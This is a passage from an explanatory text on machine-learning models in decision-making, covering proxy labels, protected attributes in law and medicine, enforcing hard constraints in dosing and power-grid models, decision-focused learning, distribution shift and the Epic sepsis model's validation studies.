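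Testing at a new hospital also breaks many associations, but not necessarily the suspected one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model that used either as a shortcut might still pass an outside test. Accuracy can also fall at a new hospital because its labels follow different rules, even if the model uses no shortcut. Balancing the suspected cue comes closer to isolating its effect. Zech and colleagues did this by setting the pneumonia rate to 5% at both hospitals.

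### When an extra input makes decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the argument for including every available input can fail when the label is a proxy. Many modellers prefer to include every input because they expect an informative one to improve the predictions and a good training method to learn to ignore a useless one.

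Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit the same number of offences on average, 4 a year. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. One person from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year, so the person from the first committed 4 offences and the person from the second committed 8. If each person's number of offences moves halfway back to the average this year, the first person will commit 4 and the second 6.

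| | Arrests last year | Offences last year | Offences next year | Arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Lightly policed neighbourhood | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |

If a model uses neighbourhood as an input, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, who will commit fewer crimes. A model that uses only past arrests predicts 1.75 arrests for both, if each neighbourhood has the same number of such people. This second model predicts arrests less accurately, but it does not rank the two people in the wrong order.

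The general result is short. As before, let *G* be the true outcome and *Y* the label, and let *D* be the change in a case's prediction of *Y* when the developer adds the input. If both models predict *Y* as well as their inputs allow, the input changes the average squared error against *G* by

E[*D*²] − 2 × E[*D* × *G*].

The first term is never negative, so the extra input helps only if it tends to raise predictions where *G* is high, and by enough to outweigh that term. In the example, *D* is +0.25 for the first person and −0.25 for the second. The average of *D*² is 0.0625 and the average of *D* × *G* is −0.25, so the error against actual crime rises by 0.56.

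In linear models, an added input always does harm if, among people with the same other inputs, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain that this often happens when an input is only weakly related to the true outcome but directly affects the label, as policing affects arrests. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include every available input is correct.

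The condition is hard to check because it depends on an outcome nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county to simulate later crimes under different assumptions. Leaving out location was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it was better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend, but the arrest data cannot show which assumption is true.

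Their second example uses a synthetic version of the health records from the study of medical spending. One model predicted future costs from 150 inputs. Another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. When a better label exists, as it did here, training on it is a more direct solution. Dropping inputs is most useful when developers have only the proxy, and even a small sample with the true outcome would help them decide which to drop.

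### The dispute over protected attributes

These results bear on an old dispute about whether a model should use race, sex or other attributes protected by discrimination law. One argument for including them is calibration. Suppose that among defendants with the same criminal record, 40% of men and 20% of women would reoffend. With equal numbers of each, a model that doesn't use sex predicts 30% for everyone. If a court detains people at or above 25%, it detains all of these women, although their true risk is below the threshold. Including sex corrects both probabilities. Leaving sex out may not make the model neutral either, because other inputs, such as occupation, can partly reveal it.

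The objection is that a man would then go to jail because of how other men behave, while a woman with the same record would not. The correction also works only if the label is equally reliable for both groups. In the health-spending data, Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, so a model that used race to predict spending could lower Black patients' priority further. Adding a protected attribute can therefore correct a bias in the other inputs, as age did for the blood test, or reproduce a bias in the label. A reviewer should find out which is more likely before arguing about accuracy.

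### Race in kidney-function equations

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. From 1999 the standard equations also included race. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the equations' developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, which the article calls a misconception. The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

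The race multiplier in estimates of kidney function could delay treatment for Black patients. In the United States, patients begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 22 would have had 19 without the multiplier. Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended an equation refitted without race for all US laboratories.

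The new equation changed how errors are distributed across racial groups. According to *CYSTATIN C*, it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others. A lower estimate can help a patient who needs a transplant but harm one who needs a drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early drug trials, in which removing the race term from the 2009 equation raised the number who would be ineligible for a cancer drug or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The effect was minimal in the study of diabetes drugs. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the new equation barely changed who counted as having kidney disease among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, although the number rose modestly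 among people of African descent.

Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, resolves much of the dispute. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study, found that the new creatinine equation was less accurate for Black than for White patients, but found no such difference for equations with cystatin C. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of US studies, found that equations combining both substances had the same average bias in Black and non-Black people, though the estimate for Black people was much less certain. When a model uses race as a proxy for something doctors can measure, paying for the measurement may be better than keeping race or simply removing it.

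### Sex in European insurance

Sex predicts the cost of some insurance well, but EU law forbids insurers from using it to set individual prices. A 2004 directive introduced the ban and let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the exemption in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. The court reasoned that an exemption with no end date conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ban has applied to new policies since 21 December 2012.

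Suppose car-insurance claims average €600 a year for men and €400 for women. With 100 customers of each sex, a single price has to be €500 to cover claims, so women pay €100 more than their average cost. If a quarter of the women cancel because of this, the price rises to about €514. The benefit of a single price is that a careful male driver no longer pays extra for other men's accidents.

European Commission guidelines still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, as long as they affect risk in their own right. A model that predicts sex from the other inputs could therefore reveal a proxy without showing that using it is illegal. The insurer would also need evidence that the factor predicts claims among men and women separately.

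### The law in the United States and the EU

US rules on using race, sex or age in models differ by field. Most states let car insurers price by sex, while California and a few others forbid it. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but a statistically sound credit score may use age if it does not count old age against the applicant. Employers may not adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, so they cannot fix a poorly calibrated hiring test by giving each group its own threshold. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a criminal risk score that took account of sex to improve accuracy. In health care, a federal rule that took effect in May 2025 required providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not ban these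 inputs.

Leaving out a protected attribute does not always satisfy the law. US courts recognise claims of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such claims low priority, and later that year the consumer-finance regulator moved to drop them from its credit rules. In employment, the statute itself provides for these claims, so workers can still sue.

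EU law forbids employers and most service providers to treat people differently by race or sex, with narrow exceptions. It also forbids neutral-looking rules that put people of one race or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. To check for this, a developer needs to know which group each person belongs to, but data-protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data. The AI Act of 2024 therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only when other data would not be enough.

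## Meeting constraints that must hold in every case

A *hard constraint* is a requirement that must hold in every case, however much it reduces a model's accuracy. For example, a legal ban on using race in a lending model applies to every loan. Other hard constraints limit a model's output. A dosing program must not exceed the maximum safe dose, a grid operator must not send more power through a line than it can carry, and a benefits office must not pay someone whom the law excludes. By contrast, a large enough benefit can outweigh an error cost, such as the harm of an unnecessary operation.

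Averages can hide breaches of a hard constraint. If a program keeps to the maximum dose in 99.9% of a million prescriptions, 1,000 prescriptions still exceed it. At that breach rate, a test on 3,000 cases would find no breaches about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million cases without a breach.

### Penalties

The simplest way to discourage breaches is to penalise them during training. Suppose the ideal dose for a patient would be 10 mg, but the maximum is 8 mg. The developers measure the loss from a dose *x* as (*x* − 10)² and add 9 times the squared excess over 8. Above 8 mg, the total is

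(*x* − 10)² + 9(*x* − 8)².

This is smallest when 2(*x* − 10) + 18(*x* − 8) = 0, which gives *x* = 8.2, so the dose is still too high. With a penalty weight of *w*, the minimum is at *x* = 8 + 2/(1 + *w*). A weight of 199 reduces the excess to 0.01 mg, but no finite weight removes it.

A squared penalty adds almost nothing to the loss when a breach is small. A penalty proportional to the excess would give exactly 8 mg here, provided its weight was at least 4. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all patients, so a change that causes a breach for one patient can still lower the total loss by improving predictions for others. Penalties take little computation and usually make breaches smaller or rarer, but they don't guarantee that the constraint holds in any given case.

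### Correcting or restricting the output

*Projection* replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one, here 8 mg. This is harder when several limits interact. In a power grid, for example, total generation must match demand and no power station may exceed its capacity. *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a correction that cuts any excessive output back to the station's capacity, then shares the remaining shortfall among the stations in proportion to their operating ranges. It repeats these steps until the gap between generation and demand is below 0.005 MW.

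Suppose three stations can produce up to 100, 50 and 50 MW, demand is 160 MW, and a network proposes 110, 30 and 10 MW. Cutting the first station back to 100 MW leaves a shortfall of 20 MW. Each round divides the remaining shortfall among the stations, but half goes to the first station, which is already at its limit, so the shortfall only halves. After 12 rounds it is below the tolerance, and the stations produce almost exactly 100, 40 and 20 MW.

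Another kind of correction starts from an action known to be safe and searches towards the model's proposal. If 4 mg is safe and the model proposes 10 mg, the program tries the midpoint, 7 mg, which is permitted. It then tries 8.5 mg, which is not permitted, so it tries 7.75 mg next. The search can stop at any time and return the last permitted dose. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of search to keep local power sources within a grid's limits.

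Developers can also design a model so that it cannot produce a forbidden output. A dosing model could multiply 8 mg by a number between 0 and 1, so that the dose never exceeds 8 mg. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses a formula that raises every power station's output by the same share of its spare capacity. In the example, the stations have 0, 20 and 40 MW to spare once the first is at its limit. Raising each station's output by a third of its spare capacity covers the shortfall in one step, with outputs of 100, 36.7 and 23.3 MW. This method is fast and exact, but it requires constraints simple enough to build into a formula.

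These corrections guarantee only the constraints that someone included. Neither of the two power-station methods checks whether a line is overloaded or which station is cheapest. The corrections also depend on correct inputs. If the maximum is 5 mg per kilogram and a nurse records a 20 kg child's weight as 44 kg because the scale shows pounds, the program will allow 220 mg instead of 100 mg.

### Optimisers and run-time checks

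A model can predict the unknown quantities instead of the action, and a conventional optimiser can then use those predictions to search for the best permitted action. The optimiser can account for cost and line limits together, but it may be too slow for decisions that people must repeat thousands of times. The guarantee that every constraint holds is also weaker if a constraint depends on a prediction. For example, a plan that exactly meets predicted demand will fall short if actual demand is higher.

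A run-time check compares each output with the limits and blocks any that breach them. This suits many legal eligibility rules. If the law excludes applicants with savings above a certain amount, a line of ordinary code can enforce the rule, so a model doesn't need to learn it from past decisions. The main drawback is that the organisation needs another way to handle blocked cases.

Klamkin and colleagues use a run-time check to limit how far a plan's cost can exceed the optimum. One network proposes a plan, and another calculates a lower bound on the cost of any possible plan. If the plan costs 101 and the bound is 100, the plan costs at most 1% more than the optimum. If the gap exceeds the user's tolerance, the system uses a conventional solver instead. For a grid with 9,241 *buses* (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), the method was about 925 times as fast as the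 solver alone at a tolerance of 1%, and over 1,000 times as fast at 2%.

### Results from power grids

Power grids have become a common test of these methods because operators must often find the cheapest safe plan quickly. In *DC3*, Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) use a network to predict some of the quantities in a plan and calculate the rest from the equations that govern the grid. They then make a few small adjustments to reduce any breach of the remaining limits.

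On 100 test cases from a 57-bus grid, DC3 was about ten times as fast as a conventional solver. In 97 cases its plans cost an average of 0.22% more than the solver's. In the other three they cost up to 5.5% less, which was possible only because they slightly breached the constraints. The main results did not show these breaches because they averaged the largest breach per case over all cases, and that average rounded to 0.00. A network trained with penalties alone produced plans that appeared to cost 3% less than the solver's but did not satisfy the grid's equations. A reviewer should therefore treat a cost below the known optimum as a sign of a breach.

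In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) later tested DC3 on other optimisation problems. DC3 satisfied the equations but breached some of the other limits, and on harder problems it sometimes failed to reach an answer. Exact projection met the constraints but took 3.6 times as long as a conventional solver, which removes the main reason for using a network, its speed. Their method, FSNet, repeatedly adjusts the network's answer to reduce the total breach. It brought breaches close to zero, with objective values within 0.2% of the optimum on the simpler problems. The proof that it works assumes that a permitted answer exists and that the total breach shrinks smoothly enough for small adjustments to bring it to zero.

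*Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) describes a still faster method, which ignores limits that a plan is nowhere near breaching. On a 118-bus grid, each adjustment used an average of only 21.5 of the 372 limits on line flows. The method took 6.1 milliseconds per case, against 11.4 seconds for a conventional solver on different hardware. Its plans cost an average of 0.18% more than the solver's, and small breaches remained. A version that used every limit but made too few adjustments produced plans that looked 2.9% cheaper than the solver's because they were not feasible.

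This method processes cases in batches, and the correction for one case can depend on the other cases in its batch. That may be harmless for a grid, but a hospital could not easily defend giving two identical patients different doses because they were in different batches.

### Searching for the worst case

None of these test results shows how bad the worst breach could be. *Verification* answers this by searching a whole range of inputs mathematically. Suppose demand *d* can be anywhere from 60 to 100 MW, and a small network's plans lead a line to carry

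50 + 20 × max(0, *d* − 98) MW.

The line has a limit of 80 MW. The line carries 50 MW until demand reaches 98 MW, and exceeds its limit only when demand is above 99.5 MW. A test on 100 randomly chosen demand levels would have a 28% chance of detecting no breach.

The "max" is a typical neuron, which is off when demand is below 98 MW and on when it is above. When it is off, the line carries 50 MW. When it is on, the flow rises linearly with demand, so it peaks at 90 MW when demand reaches 100 MW. These two calculations cover every demand from 60 to 100 MW and prove that the worst breach is 10 MW.

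Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, did this for networks with 150 neurons, which have up to 2¹⁵⁰ on/off patterns. They represented each neuron's state as a variable equal to 0 or 1 and used an optimiser that can rule out large groups of patterns at once. Each customer load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table shows the largest overload on any line, averaged over five networks per grid.

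| Grid | Average over test cases | Worst in 100,000 training and test cases | Proven worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 MW | 0.0 MW | 0.0 MW |
| 118 buses | 1.35 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 buses | 2.07 MW | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 buses | 96.13 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

In the 118-bus grid, the proven worst overload is almost 33 times as large as the worst in the data. The worst cases were at the edges of the permitted range, and random samples rarely put many loads at their extremes together. Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of this grid's 99 loads would take 2⁹⁹ cases, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Venzke and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to train a network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use. For three of the grids, restricting each load in use to between 68% and 92% of its maximum reduced the worst breaches by more than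 80%.

That study used simplified power-flow equations. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks against the full equations and penalised the worst possible breach during training. The table shows the largest breach of voltage limits, as a percentage of the grid's normal voltage. "Ceiling" means verification proved no breach could be larger.

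| Grid | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, new training | Largest in 5,000 test cases, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 344% | 13% | 0% |
| 118 buses | 132% | 38% | 2% |
| 300 buses | 273% | 37% | 8% |
| 793 buses | 5,300% | 35% | 5% |

The new training also provably eliminated line overloads on the 57-bus grid. The true worst breach is known only to lie between the values in the last two columns, because the calculations used approximations and had a time limit. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even a ceiling of 35% is too high for an operator to rely on. On the largest grid, training took 42% longer, and the power delivered to individual customers matched their demand less closely than before.

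Klamkin and colleagues argue that verification is too pessimistic a test of whether to use a network, because a single extreme input can produce an alarming figure. A run-time check lets an operator use the network on most inputs and catches bad outputs as they occur. This works only where a check can detect the problem and another method can take over in time; otherwise, the worst case matters more.

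### Training a model for the decision it supports

An optimiser that uses a model's predictions enforces the constraints, but bad predictions can still lead to a poor choice among the permitted actions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose judging a prediction by the true cost of the resulting action minus the cost of the best action. Training a model to reduce this loss is called *decision-focused learning*.

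Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which always takes 30 minutes, and a back road, whose time depends on traffic. The developers use a straight line to predict the back road's time.

| Traffic level | True time, back road | Line of best fit | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23.6 | 26 |
| 1 | 34 | 29.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 36 | 34.8 | 38 |
| 3 | 38 | 40.4 | 44 |

The line of best fit has an average squared error of 10.8, compared with 20 for the other line. But at traffic level 1, a driver who relies on it would take the back road, which is 4 minutes slower than the motorway. The other line leads to the right choice at every traffic level, because its prediction is always on the same side of 30 minutes as the actual time.

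This loss is hard to use in training because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the route the same but occasionally switches it abruptly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute. In their route-planning experiments, the benefit of training with it generally grew as the model became less able to represent the true pattern. A linear model trained this way outperformed a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

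The advantage of decision-focused training can disappear when the model can represent the true pattern. In the example, a curve through all four points would predict accurately and choose correctly. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that the decision loss discards information about errors that do not change the action, so training with it can need more data than ordinary training to perform equally well. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model cannot represent the true pattern.

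A decision-focused model is also tied to the decision its developers had in mind. If the motorway's time falls to 25 minutes, the line of best fit leads to the right choice at every traffic level. The decision-focused line leads to the wrong choice at level 0, where the driver takes the motorway although the back road is 5 minutes faster. Its predictions were not good estimates of travel time, so they are a poor basis for a different decision.

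Elmachtoub and Grigas also assume that the constraints are known and fixed. Liu notes that the statistics become considerably harder when the constraints are uncertain, for example when customers' future demand for power is unknown.

### Requirements that hold only on average

Some requirements apply to a group of decisions and cannot be checked one case at a time. Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups must differ by no more than 5 percentage points. If 50 people from each group apply every month and each has a 60% chance of approval, the rates will differ by more than 5 points in about 60% of months through chance alone. With 5,000 monthly applicants from each group, this would almost never happen. The rule therefore has to specify a period and a minimum number of cases.

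The lender could still meet the rule every month by adjusting the last few decisions, but then an applicant's result would depend on who else had applied.

### Conflicting constraints and fallbacks

Constraints that are reasonable separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose 70% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B have a low risk of default, and a lender adopts three rules:

- approve everyone with a low risk;
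- approve no one with a high risk;
- approve the same share of each group.

The first two rules produce approval rates of 70% for group A and 50% for group B, which breaks the third. Approving 50% of each group means refusing some low-risk people in group A, and approving 70% means lending to some high-risk people in group B. Better predictions cannot resolve this conflict, so the lender has to drop or relax a rule.

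Constraints can also conflict in a single case. Suppose a drug does not work below 6 mg, but a patient with weak kidneys cannot safely take more than 5 mg. A method that minimises the sum of the squared violations of these limits would recommend 5.5 mg, which is both unsafe and ineffective. The program should instead report that no dose meets both limits, so that a doctor can consider another drug.

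The fallback has to be ready in advance, and doing nothing is not always safe. Venzke and colleagues kept loads at or below their stated maximum because higher loads often left no plan that satisfied every limit. When no such plan exists, an operator has to cut off some customers, and should have decided beforehand which ones to protect. Capping a dose or blocking a payment may also do harm if nobody follows up.

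### Who decides that a constraint is hard

Developers have no authority to relax an eligibility rule set by law, even if a model predicts that doing so would help people. Similarly, engineers determine how much power a line can carry, and medical regulators and doctors set maximum doses. Developers should find out who is responsible for each limit and whether anyone may make exceptions.

Economists might object that no constraint is absolute. If breaching a limit were infinitely bad, an operator would have to cut power to a hospital to avoid overloading a line by 0.1% for a minute. Most limits already reflect a trade-off, such as how much risk of side effects is acceptable, and calling them "hard" can hide that judgement from people who might want to question it. Klamkin and colleagues make one such trade-off explicit. Their model treats stations' capacities as hard constraints but lets a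 plan exceed line limits at a penalty of 150,000 per unit of overload, so a plan they call "feasible" can still overload a line.

Some limits are still worth keeping fixed, because a model may badly underestimate the harm of a rare breach, and because a rule gives people little protection if anyone can outweigh it with a predicted benefit. The people responsible can make the trade-off once, when they set the limit, and not allow the model's output to override it in individual cases.

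Analysts can help the people who set a limit by calculating how much relaxing it would reduce the loss. In the dosing example, the loss at the 8 mg maximum is (8 − 10)² = 4. Raising the maximum to 8.1 mg would reduce the loss to 3.61, a reduction of about 4 per extra milligram. Many optimisers report this figure, known as a *shadow price*, for every constraint. A high shadow price shows where a review would matter most, though it does not prove that the limit is wrong.

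## Recognising cases outside the training conditions

A model that satisfies every constraint can still make poor predictions for people unlike those in its training data. Ordinary test results don't reveal this, because developers usually draw the test set from the same records as the training data. A reviewer must check whether conditions have changed for everyone, and needs a way to recognise individual cases that the data don't cover.

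### Four ways conditions change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the cases a model is used on. The four basic kinds need different remedies.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kinds of case | The risk of people with the same recorded facts | Doctors apply a model built on younger patients to older ones | Check that the data cover the new cases, and give similar training cases more weight |
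| The base rate | How the condition shows up in the inputs | A disease is rarer in the new hospital but has the same symptoms | Correct the probabilities |
| The relation between inputs and outcome | The mix of inputs | A new treatment lowers the risk of patients with the same recorded facts | Retrain on recent outcomes |
| The measurements | The patients and their illnesses | A new scanner produces different images of the same disease | Recalibrate the instrument or convert its readings |

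The data alone may not show which kind of data shift has occurred. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so investigators reweight the data. The predictions barely improve, because the failure is caused by the two hospitals using different monitoring equipment.

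Suppose average creatinine is 10% higher at the second hospital. The model's higher risk predictions are right if the patients there have worse kidney function, but wrong if the hospital's laboratory analyser reads 10% too high. Sending the same blood samples to both hospitals' laboratories would show which is the case.

Measurement also includes what staff choose to record and when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in these choices as a separate kind of shift. Definitions can change too. COVID-19 had no diagnostic code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. Butler and colleagues believe that several of these changes usually happen together in health care.

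### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train a model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, because a rare event would otherwise give it few examples to learn from. Its probabilities are then much too high wherever the event is rare. The correction uses odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the event in use / odds of the event in training).

A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. Balanced training data have odds of 1, and a base rate of 2% has odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 10% would wrongly treat this patient if it used the uncorrected score.

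Counting people gives the same answer. On balanced data, a score of 0.80 means that ill people get this score four times as often as healthy people, for example 8% of the ill and 2% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people with a base rate of 2%, 16 of the 200 ill people and 196 of the 9,800 healthy people would get it, so 16 of the 212 people with this score, or 7.5%, would be ill.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that this correction assumes the condition looks the same in both places. It often doesn't. People who see a family doctor tend to be at an earlier stage of disease than hospital patients, so perhaps only 4% of ill people would get the high score. The correct probability would then be 8/204, or 3.9%.

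The correction also fails when the inputs are causes of the outcome instead of signs of it. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop a disease, and half the people in the training data smoke, so the base rate is 5.5%. In a town where only 10% of people smoke, the base rate is 1.9%, but a smoker's risk is still 10%. The formula would wrongly reduce it to 3.6%. A reviewer therefore has to ask why the base rate is different before applying the correction.

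A new base rate also changes how likely a positive result is to be correct. If a test detects 80% of ill people and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, 89% of its positive results are correct when half of the people tested are ill. At a base rate of 2%, only 14% are correct, although the AUC is the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found problems with calibration, decision rules and reported performance across 30 medical imaging tasks. It recommends estimating the base rate where the model will operate before adjusting anything else.

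### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, offers a model that calculates a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, and at the alert threshold the study used, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It still alerted on 18% of all stays, and sepsis occurred in only about 12% of those stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

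Much of the gap probably came from how sepsis was labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

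Performance also depends on the hospital. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it. The table gives results for whole visits, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

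| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It was most accurate where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, possibly because infections caught outside hospital are easier to recognise. The same score meant different things at different sites, so if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The results also leave out up to 30% of sepsis cases at a site, because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count for the model to use.

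*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the method of testing. The study examined the untuned second version in 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The researchers first used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay, and found an AUC of 0.86. But a doctor who sees an alert does not know whether sepsis will begin in the next eight hours. When the researchers judged individual scores by whether sepsis began in that time, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to 0.75–0.86 over a four-hour horizon, but their sites had tuned the model and they calculated the figure differently.

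A sepsis model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined, even when the patients and scores are the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to 198,494 visits and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis included only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, as doctors commonly do when they suspect sepsis. The AUC for individual scores was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

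A hospital therefore learns little from a single published AUC. It can run the model without showing anyone the scores, as the hospitals in the last study did, and test it with its own threshold, alert policy and definition of sepsis.

### Models that differ only after deployment

The sepsis studies compare one product across hospitals, but two models that perform equally well on one hospital's test data can also behave differently at another. Suppose that in the training data, every patient with failing kidneys had extra blood tests at night. One model relies on the test results and the other on their timing. They make the same predictions until a hospital starts testing everyone at night, when the second model flags every patient.

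D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the training conditions. Which model developers get may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting parameters. Unlike a shortcut, where relying on the wrong cue improves the test score, underspecification means that a model without the bad cue would score just as well, so developers have no reason to choose it based on the test.

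Ten models trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the models had almost the same calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one.

They also trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records. The models all scored similarly on ordinary test data. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, performance fell by different amounts across the models. Two models that differed only in their random starting values mostly changed their decisions for different patients or times. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data, so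 relying on it was unnecessary.

Not every difference between models is evidence of this problem. D'Amour and colleagues also compared ten models of skin disease across skin types, and chance could explain most of the extra variation within groups. Their results still support testing the exact model a hospital will use, because another model trained the same way may behave differently. Developers can train several versions, test each under changes in conditions that are likely in practice, and keep one that passes.

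### Checking a single case

Chemical regulators already require a check on individual cases. Companies use models to predict a chemical's toxicity from its molecular structure, which can replace some animal tests. In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed that such a model should have a defined *applicability domain*, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. Under EU law, a prediction can replace a test only if the chemical falls within that domain and other conditions are met.

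The simplest check compares each input with its lowest and highest values in the training data. This would catch a 30 mm tumour that someone recorded as 300 mm, but it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.6. One patient is two standard deviations above average in both, while another is two below average in height and two above in weight. Both may pass the range check, although the second combination is much rarer.

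*Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of standard deviations from the average, the squared distance is

(*a*² − 2 × 0.6 × *ab* + *b*²) / (1 − 0.6²).

This is 5 for the tall, heavy patient and 20 for the short, heavy one. If height and weight follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 8% of people are at least as unusual as the first patient, but only about 1 in 22,000 are at least as unusual as the second.

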